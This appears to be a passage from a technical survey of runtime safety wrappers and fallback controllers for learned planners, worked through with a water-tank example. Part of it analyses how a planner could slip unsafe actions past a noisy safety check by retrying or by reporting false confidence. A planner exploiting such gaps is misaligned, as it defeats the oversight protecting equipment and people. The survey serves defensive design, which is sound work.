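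Ames and colleagues consider systems in which the action u has a linear effect on how fast the state changes. The rate of change of h is then a(x) + b(x) · u, where a(x) is the rate without any action and b(x) is the sensitivity to each part of the action. For a proposal p, the wrapper solves this quadratic program:

minimize ‖u − p‖², subject to a(x) + b(x) · u ≥ −α(h(x)).

With no other constraints, the solution has a closed form like that of the 2018 safety layer, except that the sensitivities come from a model of the system and the constraint also protects later cycles.

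The tank moves in cycles, so its condition compares the margin in successive cycles:

next margin ≥ (1 − γ) × current margin,

with γ between 0 and 1 and the next margin calculated for a demand of 10. The margin is the level minus the lowest safe level. At level 30 after a refill of 4, the margin is 30 − 22 = 8. With γ = 1, the next margin only has to be zero or more, so the minimum refill is 3, as before. With γ = 0.5 the next margin has to be at least 4, which requires a refill of 5. A smaller γ makes the wrapper intervene earlier and use less of the stored water. Inside the safe set the condition always has a solution, because raising the refill by 4, or to 12 if that is closer, never reduces the margin.

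Ames and colleagues prove that if h satisfies the condition, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the set. If noise or a modeling error pushes the system slightly outside, obeying the same inequality drives it back, provided the inequality also has a solution there. At level 27 after a refill of 0, the tank's margin is −1. If demand is 10, even the largest permitted refill leaves the margin at −1, so the tank cannot recover in that cycle.

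They also prove a converse: if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, then the h that describes this set is a control barrier function on it. The inequality therefore rules out no set that a controller could protect, and the difficulty is finding such a set. Suppose a designer ignores the rate limit and uses h = level − 20, with γ = 1. At level 27 after a refill of 0, the condition requires a refill of at least 3. If the wrapper applies 3 and demand is 10, the level falls to 20 and the condition requires a refill of 10, but the rate limit permits only 7.

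Actuator limits generally cause the same problem. Singletary and colleagues note that systematic methods can construct control invariant sets when actions are unlimited, but bounded actions make this much harder. Finding the exact set then means solving a partial differential equation, and the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

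### An implicit safe set on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues test individual states with a backup maneuver, so they don't have to describe the whole set of safe states. They need a small set that is known to be safe, such as level flight well inside the limits, and a fixed controller that keeps the aircraft in it. At each moment, software simulates this controller from the current state for a fixed time. The state is safe if the simulated flight stays within every limit and ends in the small set. The margin is the smaller of the flight's closest distance to any limit and its final margin within the small set.

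The software can apply the same test to the tank with the controller that raises the refill by 4, and it gets the right answer without the formula. From level 27 after a refill of 0, the simulation gives levels of 21 and then 19, so the state is unsafe. From level 28, it gives 22, 20 and 22 while the refill rises to 12, so the state is safe.

The usual quadratic program requires calculating how this margin changes with every state variable, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft. Singletary and colleagues' software, called Guardrails, instead blends the proposed command with the backup command. It passes the pilot's command through unchanged far from the limits and gives the backup more weight near a limit, up to full control. This takes less computation, but the blended command is generally not the safe command closest to the proposal.

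The Guardrails software was tested on the VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. It reportedly kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and permitted flight area every time, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human pilot gave the commands, so the flights show that the wrapper can run on a fast, complicated machine, but not how a learned planner would behave behind it.

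### Predictive safety filters

A fixed backup maneuver can make the wrapper more cautious than necessary. If the simulated aircraft's backup is always a left turn, the software treats a state as unsafe when only a right turn would work. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses an optimizer to search for a backup plan in every cycle. Its predictive safety filter accepts a proposed action only if it can be the first step of a plan that obeys all the limits and ends in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

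For a planning horizon of N cycles and a proposal p, the filter chooses actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} to solve:

minimize ‖u₀ − p‖, subject to

- each predicted state follows from the previous state and action according to the model;
- every predicted state and action obeys the limits;
- the last predicted state lies in the terminal safe set.

The wrapper applies only u₀. The remaining actions form the backup plan, which only has to show that the system can still reach safety.

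For the tank, the terminal safe set can be the small set from before, with a refill of at least 10 and a level of at least 20. Let N be 4, and suppose the planner proposes 0 at level 30 after a refill of 0. The closest first action with a valid plan is 3, and the full plan is 3, 7, 11, 12. If demand stays at 10, this plan gives levels of 23, 20, 21 and 23. The wrapper applies 3 and stores 7, 11 and 12.

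The horizon must be long enough for a plan to reach the terminal safe set. With N = 3, the filter would raise a proposed refill from 0 to 2 even at level 90, because starting from 0, the refill could reach only 8 in the two remaining cycles, and it needs to reach 10. With N = 2 and a previous refill of 0, no plan can reach 10, so the filter would find no solution at any level.

### Why the filter does not run out of plans

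The main guarantee of a predictive safety filter is recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter has a valid plan now, it will also have one in the next cycle.

1. Suppose the filter has a valid plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that takes the system through states x₁, x₂, …, x_N, with x_N in the terminal safe set.
2. The wrapper applies u₀. If the model is exact, the system arrives at x₁.
3. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} take the system from x₁ through x₂, …, x_N. All these states and actions obey the limits, since they were part of the valid plan, and x_N is still in the terminal safe set.
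4. The remainder is therefore a valid plan of N − 1 actions. By the same argument, N − 2 actions remain valid a cycle later, and so on, until the system reaches the terminal safe set and the known controller takes over.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm follows this proof. Each cycle, it first searches for a new full-length plan. If none exists, it solves the problem again with a horizon one cycle shorter than the last horizon that worked. If the known controller keeps the system in the terminal safe set, the filter can append one of that controller's actions to the old plan, so a full-length plan always exists.

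The proof does not depend on how good the planner is. Even if every proposal is dangerous, the system stays within its limits by following earlier backup plans. But the system must start in a state from which a valid plan exists.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires an exact model or a margin for the model's errors. In the tank, planning for a demand of 10 provides this margin. If demand turns out to be 6, the level after the refill of 3 is 27 instead of 23, and the stored refills of 7, 11 and 12 still work with 4 units to spare. If demand is 13, the level is 20, which is 3 units below the lowest safe level after that refill. A shield or a barrier function would also fail here, because no method of checking can recover the missing water.

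For systems where extra water or its equivalent can also cause harm, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more at later steps of the plan. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging straight down at 0° to upright at 180° without passing 185°. Their safety filter planned 20 steps ahead with a model learned from data. With their settings, the limits tighten by 2% at the first predicted step, about 20% at the tenth and 38% at the twentieth. The filter therefore blocks some safe actions to make room for errors that may not occur. The planner broke the limits when it ran without the filter, but with it learned the swing within eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking any. It needed fewer corrections as the model improved.

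The formal result for uncertain models is weaker than this experiment might suggest. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening, a small enough model error is tolerable with a chosen probability. The theorem does not give the size of that error, so they suggest finding it through repeated simulation, which is how they chose the pendulum's settings. An operator who does the same has a proof that a suitable setting exists, but only test results to show that the setting in use is suitable.

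Even small departures from the assumptions can leave the original filter without a solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second problem, with softened constraints, that always has a solution. They prove that, under this problem's own model assumptions, solving it guides the system back toward states where the original filter works. However, the system may break a limit before it reaches those states.

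Recursive feasibility means that a valid plan exists, but the solver may still not find it before the next action is due. If the model is exact, the wrapper can apply the next stored action when the solver is late. This is less reliable when the model has errors, because the proof then uses a controller to correct the old plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger only require that this controller exists, so a cautious designer would write an explicit version, which the software may otherwise lack when the solver is late.

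All of this also assumes that the wrapper has accurate information about the current state. If a sensor reads 30 when the level is 27, the filter checks actions against the wrong level and may allow an unsafe one. A later section covers which guarantees still hold when the state is measured incorrectly.

### Choosing between the methods

On the tank, all three methods can enforce the same minimum refill of 3 at level 30. Their costs differ on larger systems.

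| | Shield | Control barrier function | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Finite states and options, including rules about sequences | Continuous, with known equations | Continuous, with a model the solver can optimize over |
| Work in advance | Solve the game | Find a valid h | Find a small terminal safe set and an error bound |
| Work in each cycle | Look up the state | Solve one small quadratic program | Optimize a plan of N steps |
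| Main obstacle to scaling | Each added component multiplies the number of states | Actuator limits make h hard to find | The solver may be too slow |
| Source of conservatism | A coarse abstraction | A small set or a cautious α | A short horizon, a small terminal set and tightened limits |

A shield suits decisions with a short list of options and minimum running times, such as which chillers to start. A barrier function suits fast control of a machine with well-known physics. For a plant that makes a decision every 15 minutes, a predictive filter is often the easiest to set up, because the solver has plenty of time and engineers usually know at least one steady state that the plant can hold. None of the three methods ensures that the planner makes progress. For example, a filter can keep a system safe while the system stands still.

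### Certifying whole plans in advance

Checking a plan is harder when the machine cannot follow it exactly. *FaSTrack*, by Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, describes a method in which a fast planner uses a simple model and a second controller makes the real machine follow the plan. Before operation, software calculates the furthest the machine could stray from the plan, even if the planner makes the hardest moves to follow that its model allows. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by that distance. For example, if a controller could keep the tank within 3 units of any planned level, the wrapper would only need to check that the plan never goes below 23 to keep the actual level from falling below 20.

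This distance is large because the worst case assumes a planner that moves to escape the machine following it, which few planners do. Herbert and colleagues reduce the problem by combining a fast planner that needs a wide margin with a slower one that needs a narrow margin and takes over near obstacles. Switching to the slower planner requires its own check, since the machine may initially be too far from the plan for the narrower margin to hold.

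Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, apply a similar separation to generative planners, which produce a whole path at once and often have millions of parameters. Tools that calculate everything a neural network could do work only for networks with a few hundred neurons, so they leave the planner unverified. Instead, they take one of its paths, train a small network (two layers of eight neurons in most of their tests) to follow it, and calculate a region that contains every position the machine could reach from a given set of starting states under bounded disturbances. If the region touches no obstacle and ends at the goal, they add the path to a library. In operation, the planner proposes a path and the wrapper follows the most similar one in the library.

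In simulations of a planar drone, 78.5% of a diffusion model's paths were safe when the drone executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small network followed them. For flow matching, another type of generative planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. Paths that a vision-language model drew for a wheeled vehicle were safe in only 16% of 50 trials, even with the small network. Nath and colleagues certified 100% safety for the starting states they selected. Part of this improvement comes from discarding paths that failed the check, so the result doesn't show that the small network could make every proposed path safe.

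Two comparisons show the weaknesses of relying on testing or on a learned safety function. A million random simulations of one path found only seven collisions, while the calculated region overlapped the obstacle immediately. That region is larger than the set of positions the machine can actually reach, so an overlap does not prove that a collision will happen, but here it correctly flagged the path. A barrier function learned by another network kept the vehicle safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. Training had enforced the barrier inequality only at sampled states, but the safety guarantee requires it to hold everywhere.

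The calculation took between 52 seconds and 36 minutes per case, with the longest time for a drone with 12 state variables. This is too slow for most decision cycles, so the library has to be built beforehand. When obstacles move, the wrapper can compare the stored regions with the new layout in about an eighth of a second. The library also has to be large enough to contain a path close to the one the planner proposes. If each sampled path has a 5% chance of being close enough, 60 samples give a 95% chance of finding one, according to a bound proved for systems without disturbances. The certificates cover 100 steps, or 5 to 10 seconds in these tests. After that, safety depends on whether the machine can remain at the goal, which a terminal safe set is meant to ensure.

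### Checkpoints and a remaining budget

The same reasoning applies to limits on a whole task, such as the fuel a vehicle needs to finish its trip. The state then includes the remaining fuel and the checkpoints already visited, just as it includes the previous refill in the tank example.

Tsai and Hariri check such limits in a driving simulator. Their software simulates a proposed command for a fixed number of steps. After each step, it checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to a possible collision and the position on the road. It also checks that the vehicle has stayed out of restricted zones and can still complete the remaining checkpoints within its budget. If any check fails, it rejects the command and starts the fallback.

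Each method ran 108 times with deliberately inserted faulty commands, such as ones that skipped a checkpoint. The vehicle completed its mission in 44% of runs without a wrapper and in 73% with the full check. A version that looked ahead but checked only driving safety reached 48% and never detected that a mission had become impossible. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, the full check raised a learned driving policy's completion rate from 28% to 75%.

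Looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and cut the number of times the fallback started from about 17 per run to about 5. Longer horizons added almost nothing. Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the software rejected commands that were fine. The rate was 1% for one step, 8% for four, 11% for six and 2% for eight. The drop at eight steps may be chance, because the success rates in this test are all close to multiples of one sixth, which would fit as few as six runs per horizon.

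In all 30 failed runs analyzed, the fallback had started but did not rescue the mission. Detection was late or missing in only nine of them. Dense traffic and persistent faults contributed to many of the failures, but the algorithm also simulates the proposed command without checking whether the fallback would work from the resulting states. A predictive safety filter would add that check, accepting a command only if the vehicle could still follow its lane, slow down and finish the trip after the next step. It would also reject more commands in dense traffic, where the vehicle often could not do this.

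## When does a fallback take over, and when does the planner regain control?

A fallback can satisfy the hard constraints only from certain states. The wrapper therefore has to identify those states and hand control to the fallback before the system leaves them.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for switching between a planner and a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines an unverified main controller (which can be a learned planner), a simpler fallback that has been verified, and a rule that determines which of the two runs the equipment.

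The safety argument requires engineers to show three things:

- There is a known recovery region, and from every state in it the fallback keeps the hard constraints forever, given the assumed disturbances.
- The switching rule hands over control before the system can leave this region, even with delays in sensing and computing.
- A failure of the planner cannot stop the switch or the fallback from running. If they all share one computer, for example, a planner that uses up the memory could disable its own safeguard.

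Engineers do not have to prove anything about the planner. A bad planner makes the fallback run more often, which reduces performance but not safety. Engineers can also retrain or replace the planner without repeating the proofs, as long as the equipment, fallback and switch stay the same.

To decide when to switch, the wrapper calculates every state the equipment could reach before the next opportunity to switch, and accepts the proposal only if all of them lie in the recovery region. The tank's fallback can recover from any level of 28 or more after a refill of 0, and demand can take 10 units in the meantime, so the wrapper accepts a refill of 0 at level 38 but not at level 37. If a takeover needed one extra cycle to take effect, the wrapper would have to reject a refill of 0 below level 48.

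A weaker fallback leaves the planner less freedom. For example, if the tank's fallback held the last refill, the planner could never choose a refill below 10.

### Committing to a plan and its fallback

If the planner proposes a sequence of actions, the wrapper can work out the switching moment several cycles ahead. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, describe an algorithm that follows the planner's trajectory up to the latest safe moment and the fallback after it. Each round has five steps:

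1. Take the planner's trajectory for the next T seconds.
2. Simulate the machine following it to the end and then switching to the fallback.
3. Check that the simulated path stays within the area the sensors show to be safe, with a margin for tracking error, and that it ends in a set of states where the fallback can remain safely.
4. If the check fails, try an earlier switching time, working backward in equal steps.
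5. Commit to the first path that passes. If none does, keep following the path from the previous round.

Suppose the tank is at level 60 after a refill of 0, the planner proposes four more refills of 0, and worst-case demand is 10 per cycle. Following the whole plan could bring the level down to 20, which is too low for the fallback to take over safely. Stopping after three steps leaves at least 30, which is enough, so the wrapper commits to three refills of 0 followed by the fallback's refills of 4, 8 and 12. In the worst case, the levels are 50, 40, 30, 24, 22 and 24. If customers draw nothing in the first cycle, the level is still 60, and the wrapper moves the takeover one cycle later in the next round. If the planner crashes, the wrapper can follow the rest of the refills it has already committed to, which keep the tank safe.

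The safety proof resembles the one for predictive safety filters. In each round, the system either commits to a new path that ends where the fallback can stay or keeps the old path. The proof assumes that areas the sensors report as safe are safe, and that later readings never reclassify them as unsafe. An obstacle that appears without warning in one of these areas would violate the assumption.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter tracing the edge of a spreading wildfire, with a target speed of 15 m/s and a target distance of 100 meters. The fallback flew directly away from the fire, faster than the fire could spread. With the planner alone, the helicopter entered the fire three times, going up to 32 meters in. With gatekeeper, it stayed at least 49 meters away and averaged 14.9 m/s at a mean distance of 108 meters. An earlier filter that blends the planner's and the fallback's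 commands was also safe, but it kept the helicopter an average of 240 meters away and slowed it to 10.1 m/s. Gatekeeper's median computing time was 3.4 milliseconds per round. The planner was a conventional optimizer, but the proof would be the same for a learned one.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

The simplest fallback stops the equipment or holds its last setting. This works for a cart in an empty warehouse, but it fails when the process or its surroundings keep changing. For example, a wildfire can reach a hovering helicopter, and servers keep producing heat after their chillers stop.

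Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulated two such cases. In the first, a hospital robot with a top speed of 2.85 m/s meets stretchers that move at 3.0 m/s and fill the corridor. Stopping would block them, and they would catch up if it retreated along the corridor, so it has to wait in a side room. In the second, a car approaches obstacles on a patch of black ice with a quarter of the normal friction. Braking was a valid fallback on the dry road, but the car has no information about the ice until it is on it. With braking as their only fallback, four existing safety filters failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials at 10 m/s. Failures include collisions and cases where the filter found no solution.

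### Falling back on conventional rules

A plant that ran on conventional rules before it adopted a learned planner already has a fallback. Google's cooling system, for example, returns to such rules. The old controller is familiar and has a long operating record, but that record covers only the states it used to encounter, and the planner may take the plant into others. Engineers therefore still need to establish the recovery region, the set of states from which the old controller can return the plant to safe operation.

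In an early example of self-driving on public roads, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (*SafetyNet*, 2021) trained a neural planner on 300 hours of human driving and used it in downtown San Francisco. A rule-based layer checked whether each trajectory was physically feasible, obeyed traffic rules and avoided the predicted positions of other road users. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated alternatives that kept the car's speed, kept its distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and, among those that passed, chose the one closest to the planner's trajectory.

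In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and uncomfortable braking from 313 events to 24, but events in which the car fell behind the human driver rose by 29.5%. The layer did not guarantee safety. It relied on predictions of what other road users would do, and Vitelli and colleagues did not establish a region from which one of its maneuvers would always work.

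### Planning a better recovery

A fixed fallback usually ignores the task. If a robot is about to hit an obstacle, for example, the fallback may stop it when it could have driven around. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the fixed fallback as a safety test but search for a better action to apply. If the planner's proposal would lead to a state from which the fallback cannot recover, software looks for a sequence of n actions that maximizes

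r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ,

where r is the reward at each step, γ is a discount factor below 1, and Q is the learned estimate of the reward after the last step. The fallback must be able to recover from every state along the sequence. The wrapper applies the first action and repeats the process in the next cycle. If the search finds nothing, the fixed fallback takes over. A wrong estimate Q can therefore lead to a poor recovery but not an unsafe one.

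When the tank is at level 35 and the previous refill was 0, the fixed fallback would replace a proposed refill of 0 with a refill of 4. A refill of 1 is also admissible, so a recovery search that accounts for the cost of water could choose 1 instead.

Banerjee and colleagues compared their method with ordinary model predictive shielding, which always applies the fixed fallback. In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, their method averaged about 21 takeovers per episode, compared with 90 for the fixed fallback. (These averages come from the results for each task. The paper's text instead gives 24.7 and 124.1.) In one of the hardest tasks, a robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. The fixed fallback pushed the robot back out each time it got too close, and the robot then tried again. This caused 240 takeovers per episode, compared with 24 with planned recoveries.

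Some of this improvement came from the planner learning from the recoveries during training, so a finished planner might benefit less. The search assumed a perfect model and took about 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code, which is fast enough for a cooling plant but too slow for a drone. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the reward lost in recovery has a bound proportional to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps searched. The bound shrinks slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, extending the search from 5 steps to 10 lowers it by only 5%.

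### Testing several fallbacks in parallel

Kim and colleagues prepare a library of simple maneuvers, such as stopping, reversing or changing lanes. In each control step, their software simulates a few seconds of each maneuver and records how close it comes to a limit. Each maneuver that stays within the limits provides a barrier inequality like those in the previous section. The software chooses the inequality that permits the largest range of actions, then applies the action in that range closest to the planner's proposal. It carries out a maneuver directly only if no inequality has a solution, and in that case it uses the maneuver with the largest margin.

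In the hospital, the software generated routes into nearby rooms as the robot moved and added them to the fallback library. The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases. Four filters whose only fallback was to retrace the robot's route each succeeded in between 0 and 14 cases. Because Kim and colleagues designed the tests so that a fixed fallback could become invalid, these scores are weak evidence of performance in ordinary operation.

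A more informative comparison used the same library with a rule that chose the maneuver requiring the smallest immediate change to the planner's action. This rule succeeded in only one of 100 cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that it let the robot continue along the corridor until it was too late to turn off. A wrapper that changes each action as little as possible can therefore perform badly if its test for a safe escape is too optimistic.

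On the icy road, the library method had no failures in 100 trials. An older method that solves a separate optimization for each fallback also had none, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, compared with 6 for the library method. In a simulated warehouse, a drone with four directional maneuvers, plus stopping and its normal controller, failed in 8% of trials. With 64 directions it had no failures, and computing time rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds. But a larger library does not always make much difference. In another drone test, a closely related filter with one fallback succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, and the library method succeeded in all 100.

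The guarantee is weaker than Simplex's. Simulating a maneuver for 7.2 seconds, as in the hospital, does not show that it stays safe afterward. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only if the equipment and its constraints do not change and every fallback meets stricter conditions, including that it end in a safe place. The black-ice test violates the requirement that the equipment and its constraints stay the same.

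### Returning control to the planner

If the planner regains control as soon as its proposals pass the check, the fallback can have to take over again almost immediately. Suppose the tank's planner is faulty and always proposes 0, while demand is steady at 5. The wrapper applies the rate limit first, so after a refill of 8 it changes the proposal from 0 to 4. It then checks the result, and if that is not admissible, the fallback raises the refill by 4.

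Starting from level 60, the planner keeps control until the level reaches 35. After that, the tank settles into a pattern that repeats every eight cycles:

| Cycle | Level before | In control | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | Fallback | 8 |
| 2 | 37 | Planner | 4 |
| 3 | 36 | Fallback | 8 |
| 4 | 39 | Planner | 4 |
| 5 | 38 | Planner | 0 |
| 6 | 33 | Fallback | 4 |
| 7 | 32 | Fallback | 8 |
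| 8 | 35 | Planner | 4 |

The tank stays safe, but the fallback takes over three times in eight cycles, and the valve moves by the maximum amount in every cycle. Neither controller would do this on its own. A safety filter that made the smallest correction in whole units would also avoid it, settling at a refill of 5 and a level of 27.

One remedy is to use separate thresholds for takeover and return, called hysteresis. The wrapper still takes over when a proposal is inadmissible, but returns control only once the level reaches 60. Under this rule, the fallback runs for five cycles and the planner for seven, so there is one takeover every 12 cycles. The valve moves in half of the cycles.

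Another option is a minimum time in fallback. With a minimum of six cycles, takeovers occur every 14 or 15 cycles. But a timer does not measure whether the tank has recovered. If demand rises to 10 and the fallback starts at level 28, the level has only returned to 28 when the six cycles end. The planner then regains control for a single cycle before the wrapper takes over again. The threshold of 60 would keep the fallback running for 22 cycles here. Operators can require both the minimum time and the threshold.

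The fallback can safely delay returning control to the planner as long as it can run indefinitely, although the delay may waste water or time. Delaying a takeover is not safe, so the safety check must override any rule that guarantees the planner a minimum time in control or sets a minimum time between plan changes (covered in a later section).

A return rule can also keep the planner from ever regaining control. If the fallback held the tank at level 40, the tank would never reach the return threshold of 60. The order of checks matters too. If the wrapper rejected proposals that broke the rate limit instead of adjusting them, the planner's proposal of 0 would fail whenever the last refill was above 4, and the fallback would stay at 12 permanently.

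Agrawal and colleagues found a similar deadlock in gatekeeper. The algorithm requires every path to keep a distance R from danger to allow for tracking error. If the fallback leaves the machine exactly R from an obstacle, a small error in its estimated position makes every new path fail the check. They therefore require the fallback to end at least R + r away, where r is the largest expected error in the estimate. The extra distance lets the planner start again and is not needed for safety. With R at 3 meters and r at 1 meter, the machine has to end at least 4 meters away.

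### Smooth transfer

Even a well-timed switch can jolt the equipment if the two controllers calculate different settings. This is common when the fallback has a memory. Many plant controllers add up past errors to remove a lasting offset, and an idle one may keep adding up errors it cannot correct. If the planner holds a valve at 40% while the idle controller's output climbs to 90%, a switch makes the valve jump by 50 points. To avoid this, engineers use bumpless transfer, which means continually resetting the idle controller's memory so that its output matches the setting in use.

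The wrapper can also blend the two commands, shifting the weight from one controller to the other over several cycles. It has to check the blended action too. If the planner would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average of the two leads straight into the obstacle.

Blending is less risky when control returns to the planner than during a takeover, when the fallback may need its full strength at once. Suppose the tank's fallback raised the refill by 2 per cycle instead of 4 to make the takeover gentler. After a refill of 0, the tank could lose 8, 6, 4 and 2 units over four cycles before the refill reached 10, so the lowest safe level would be 40 instead of 28. The wrapper would have to reject a refill of 0 when the level was below 50. If it kept the old threshold of 38, the level could fall to 8 during the takeover.

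## What is guaranteed when the state is uncertain and the planner may try again?

A Simplex safety proof does not depend on the planner, so operators can install new versions of a learned model faster than engineers could recertify the whole plant.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot controller in which a learned model predicts the progress and collision risk of 8 or 16 candidate movements, and a fixed rule removes every candidate that breaks the robot's limits. The model can only reorder the remaining candidates, so its errors cannot change which limits the rule enforces.

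The fixed rule still needs a map of free space, which is built from sensor readings that are correct only with a certain confidence. If no candidate passes, the robot stops or backs up. If that does not help, the software requests a larger, more varied batch of candidates and tests again. Uncertain readings and repeated tries can together invalidate the guarantee that safety depends only on the wrapper.

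### How retries raise the risk

A false admission is the acceptance of an action that is not admissible. When readings are noisy, a designer might set the wrapper's test so that any given inadmissible action has at most a 5% chance of passing. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show why this is not enough. (Their paper is a draft from September 2026, with proofs but no experiments.)

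In their example, every candidate is inadmissible, and the wrapper tests each one against a separate noisy reading. The planner submits candidates until one passes. If each test has a false-admission rate of α and the tests are independent, all k tests reject correctly with probability (1 − α)^k, so

probability of a false admission = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

At a rate of 5%, this is 40% for ten tries and 92% for fifty. This applies to any planner that proposes again after each rejection, even one that is not adversarial, and people normally run language models and sampling planners this way.

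The result depends on how the reading errors are related. Suppose the tank is just below level 32 after a refill of 0, so a refill of 2 is slightly too small. If the wrapper takes a fresh reading for every try, a planner that keeps proposing 2 will eventually get it approved because a reading is too high. If the wrapper takes one reading per cycle and uses it for every try, the errors are fully dependent, so the proposal passes every time or fails every time, and retries leave the risk at 5%.

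The risk is greatest when the errors never coincide. Their probabilities then add up, and the risk is min(1, kα), which is higher than for independent errors. For example, if each of 20 equally likely misreadings lets through a different inadmissible action, a planner that tries all 20 is certain to get one accepted.

| Tries | Full dependence | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
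| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

An operator who does not know how the errors are related has to assume the values in the last column. A learned score makes a poor gate for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues' collision predictor missed 14% of collisions in simulation. If all 16 candidates led to a collision and the misses were independent, at least one would pass 91% of the time.

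### Caps, stricter tests and certified sets

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of tries. With at most three tries per cycle, the risk is at most 15%, and the fallback takes over after the third rejection. A cooldown, the minimum time between two calls to the planner, also limits tries per hour. A cap is easy to enforce, but three tries still allow up to three times the original risk, and the fallback runs more often.

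The wrapper can instead apply a stricter test to each try. If the planner may try 50 times, a false-admission rate of 0.1% per try keeps the chance of any false admission at 5% or less, however the errors are related. The stricter test also rejects more good proposals. If the tank's level reading has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a 5% test accepts a refill of 2 at readings of 33.6 or more, while a 0.1% test requires at least 35.1.

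Both remedies account only for proposals that reach the wrapper. A planner often receives the same readings as the wrapper, so it may be able to work out which candidate will pass and submit only that one. In Wan and colleagues' example, a planner that did this with fifty candidates would have a 92% chance of a false admission on its first submission. To cover this case, the designer would have to divide the permitted error rate by the number of actions the planner could consider, which is infinite for a continuous setting.

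Wan and colleagues fix this problem by certifying a set of actions before the planner chooses. The wrapper first estimates a range of possible states, then finds the actions that are admissible in all of them. Suppose the tank's level reading is 33, with an error of at most 2, and the last refill was 0. The true level is then between 31 and 35. A refill of 2 is admissible at 33 but not at 31, so the wrapper excludes it and, in whole units, certifies only refills of 3 and 4.

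The planner can then make any number of proposals without raising the risk of a false admission. Each proposal is either in the set or not, and a false admission is possible only if the true level is outside the range, which extra proposals do not make more likely. Wan and colleagues call the certification setwise sound if the set contains no inadmissible action.

Setwise certification permits unlimited retries, but the set can be hard to calculate for a complicated plant, and the wrapper blocks some actions that are admissible in the true state. The wrapper does not have to list the set, because a quadratic program defines one through its constraints. Barrier-function filters therefore already satisfy the condition when the state is known and the model is correct.

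### The separation theorem

Let A(x) be the set of admissible actions in state x, x_t the true state in cycle t, and Â_t the set that the wrapper certifies. The certification fails if Â_t contains any action outside A(x_t). Wan and colleagues prove that in each cycle,

highest probability, over all planners, of applying an inadmissible proposal = P(Â_t ⊄ A(x_t)).

"All planners" includes ones that know the true state, the sensor noise and the certified set. The theorem needs a no-bypass assumption, which has three parts:

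- The equipment applies a proposal only if it lies in the certified set, and otherwise the fallback takes over.
- The planner has no other route to the equipment.
- Nothing the planner reports can weaken the certification.

The wrapper may use the planner's suggestions to narrow the set of allowed actions, since removing actions never makes the set unsound. But if the wrapper skips a check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a planner that always reports high confidence can get any action accepted.

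The proof starts from the no-bypass assumption, under which the equipment applies only proposals in the certified set. It can therefore apply an inadmissible one only if the certification has failed. Conversely, whenever the certification fails, the set contains an inadmissible proposal, and some planner will pick it. In the worst case, then, the probability of applying an inadmissible proposal equals the probability that the certification fails.

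To extend this to many cycles, Wan and colleagues add a certificate assumption. Before operation, engineers must show that the hard constraints hold as long as every applied proposal is admissible and the fallback starts only while all earlier certified sets were sound. This argument may itself fail with a probability of at most η. If ᾱ_t is the highest probability that the certification fails in cycle t, whatever happened before, then

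P(breach within T cycles) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

If every set is sound and the certificate holds, no breach can occur. A breach therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. This sum has no term for the planner, so the operator can replace the planner even during a run.

For one cycle, an operator can keep the risk of applying an inadmissible proposal within a given limit for every planner if and only if the certification's failure rate is within that limit. The result for many cycles gives a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because an inadmissible action does not always cause a breach. For example, a refill of 0 at level 30 is inadmissible, but if demand stays at 5 and the fallback takes over in the next cycle, the level never falls below 24.

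The theorem covers one wrapper on the only path to the equipment. If several wrappers guard separate channels, the limits on each one's risk must be derived again, because the information one wrapper needs can depend on what another will do.

### Adding up the risk over time

A small risk in each cycle accumulates. A plant that plans every five minutes has 288 cycles a day. If certification fails with probability 0.0001 per cycle, the bound on the risk is 288 × 0.0001 = 2.9% a day, plus the certificate's own risk η. After 10,000 cycles, or about 35 days, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. To keep this part of the risk below 1% a year, the failure rate has to be below about one in 10 million cycles. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 31 million independent cycles without a failure.

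Wan and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the risk by its source:

P(breach) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η.

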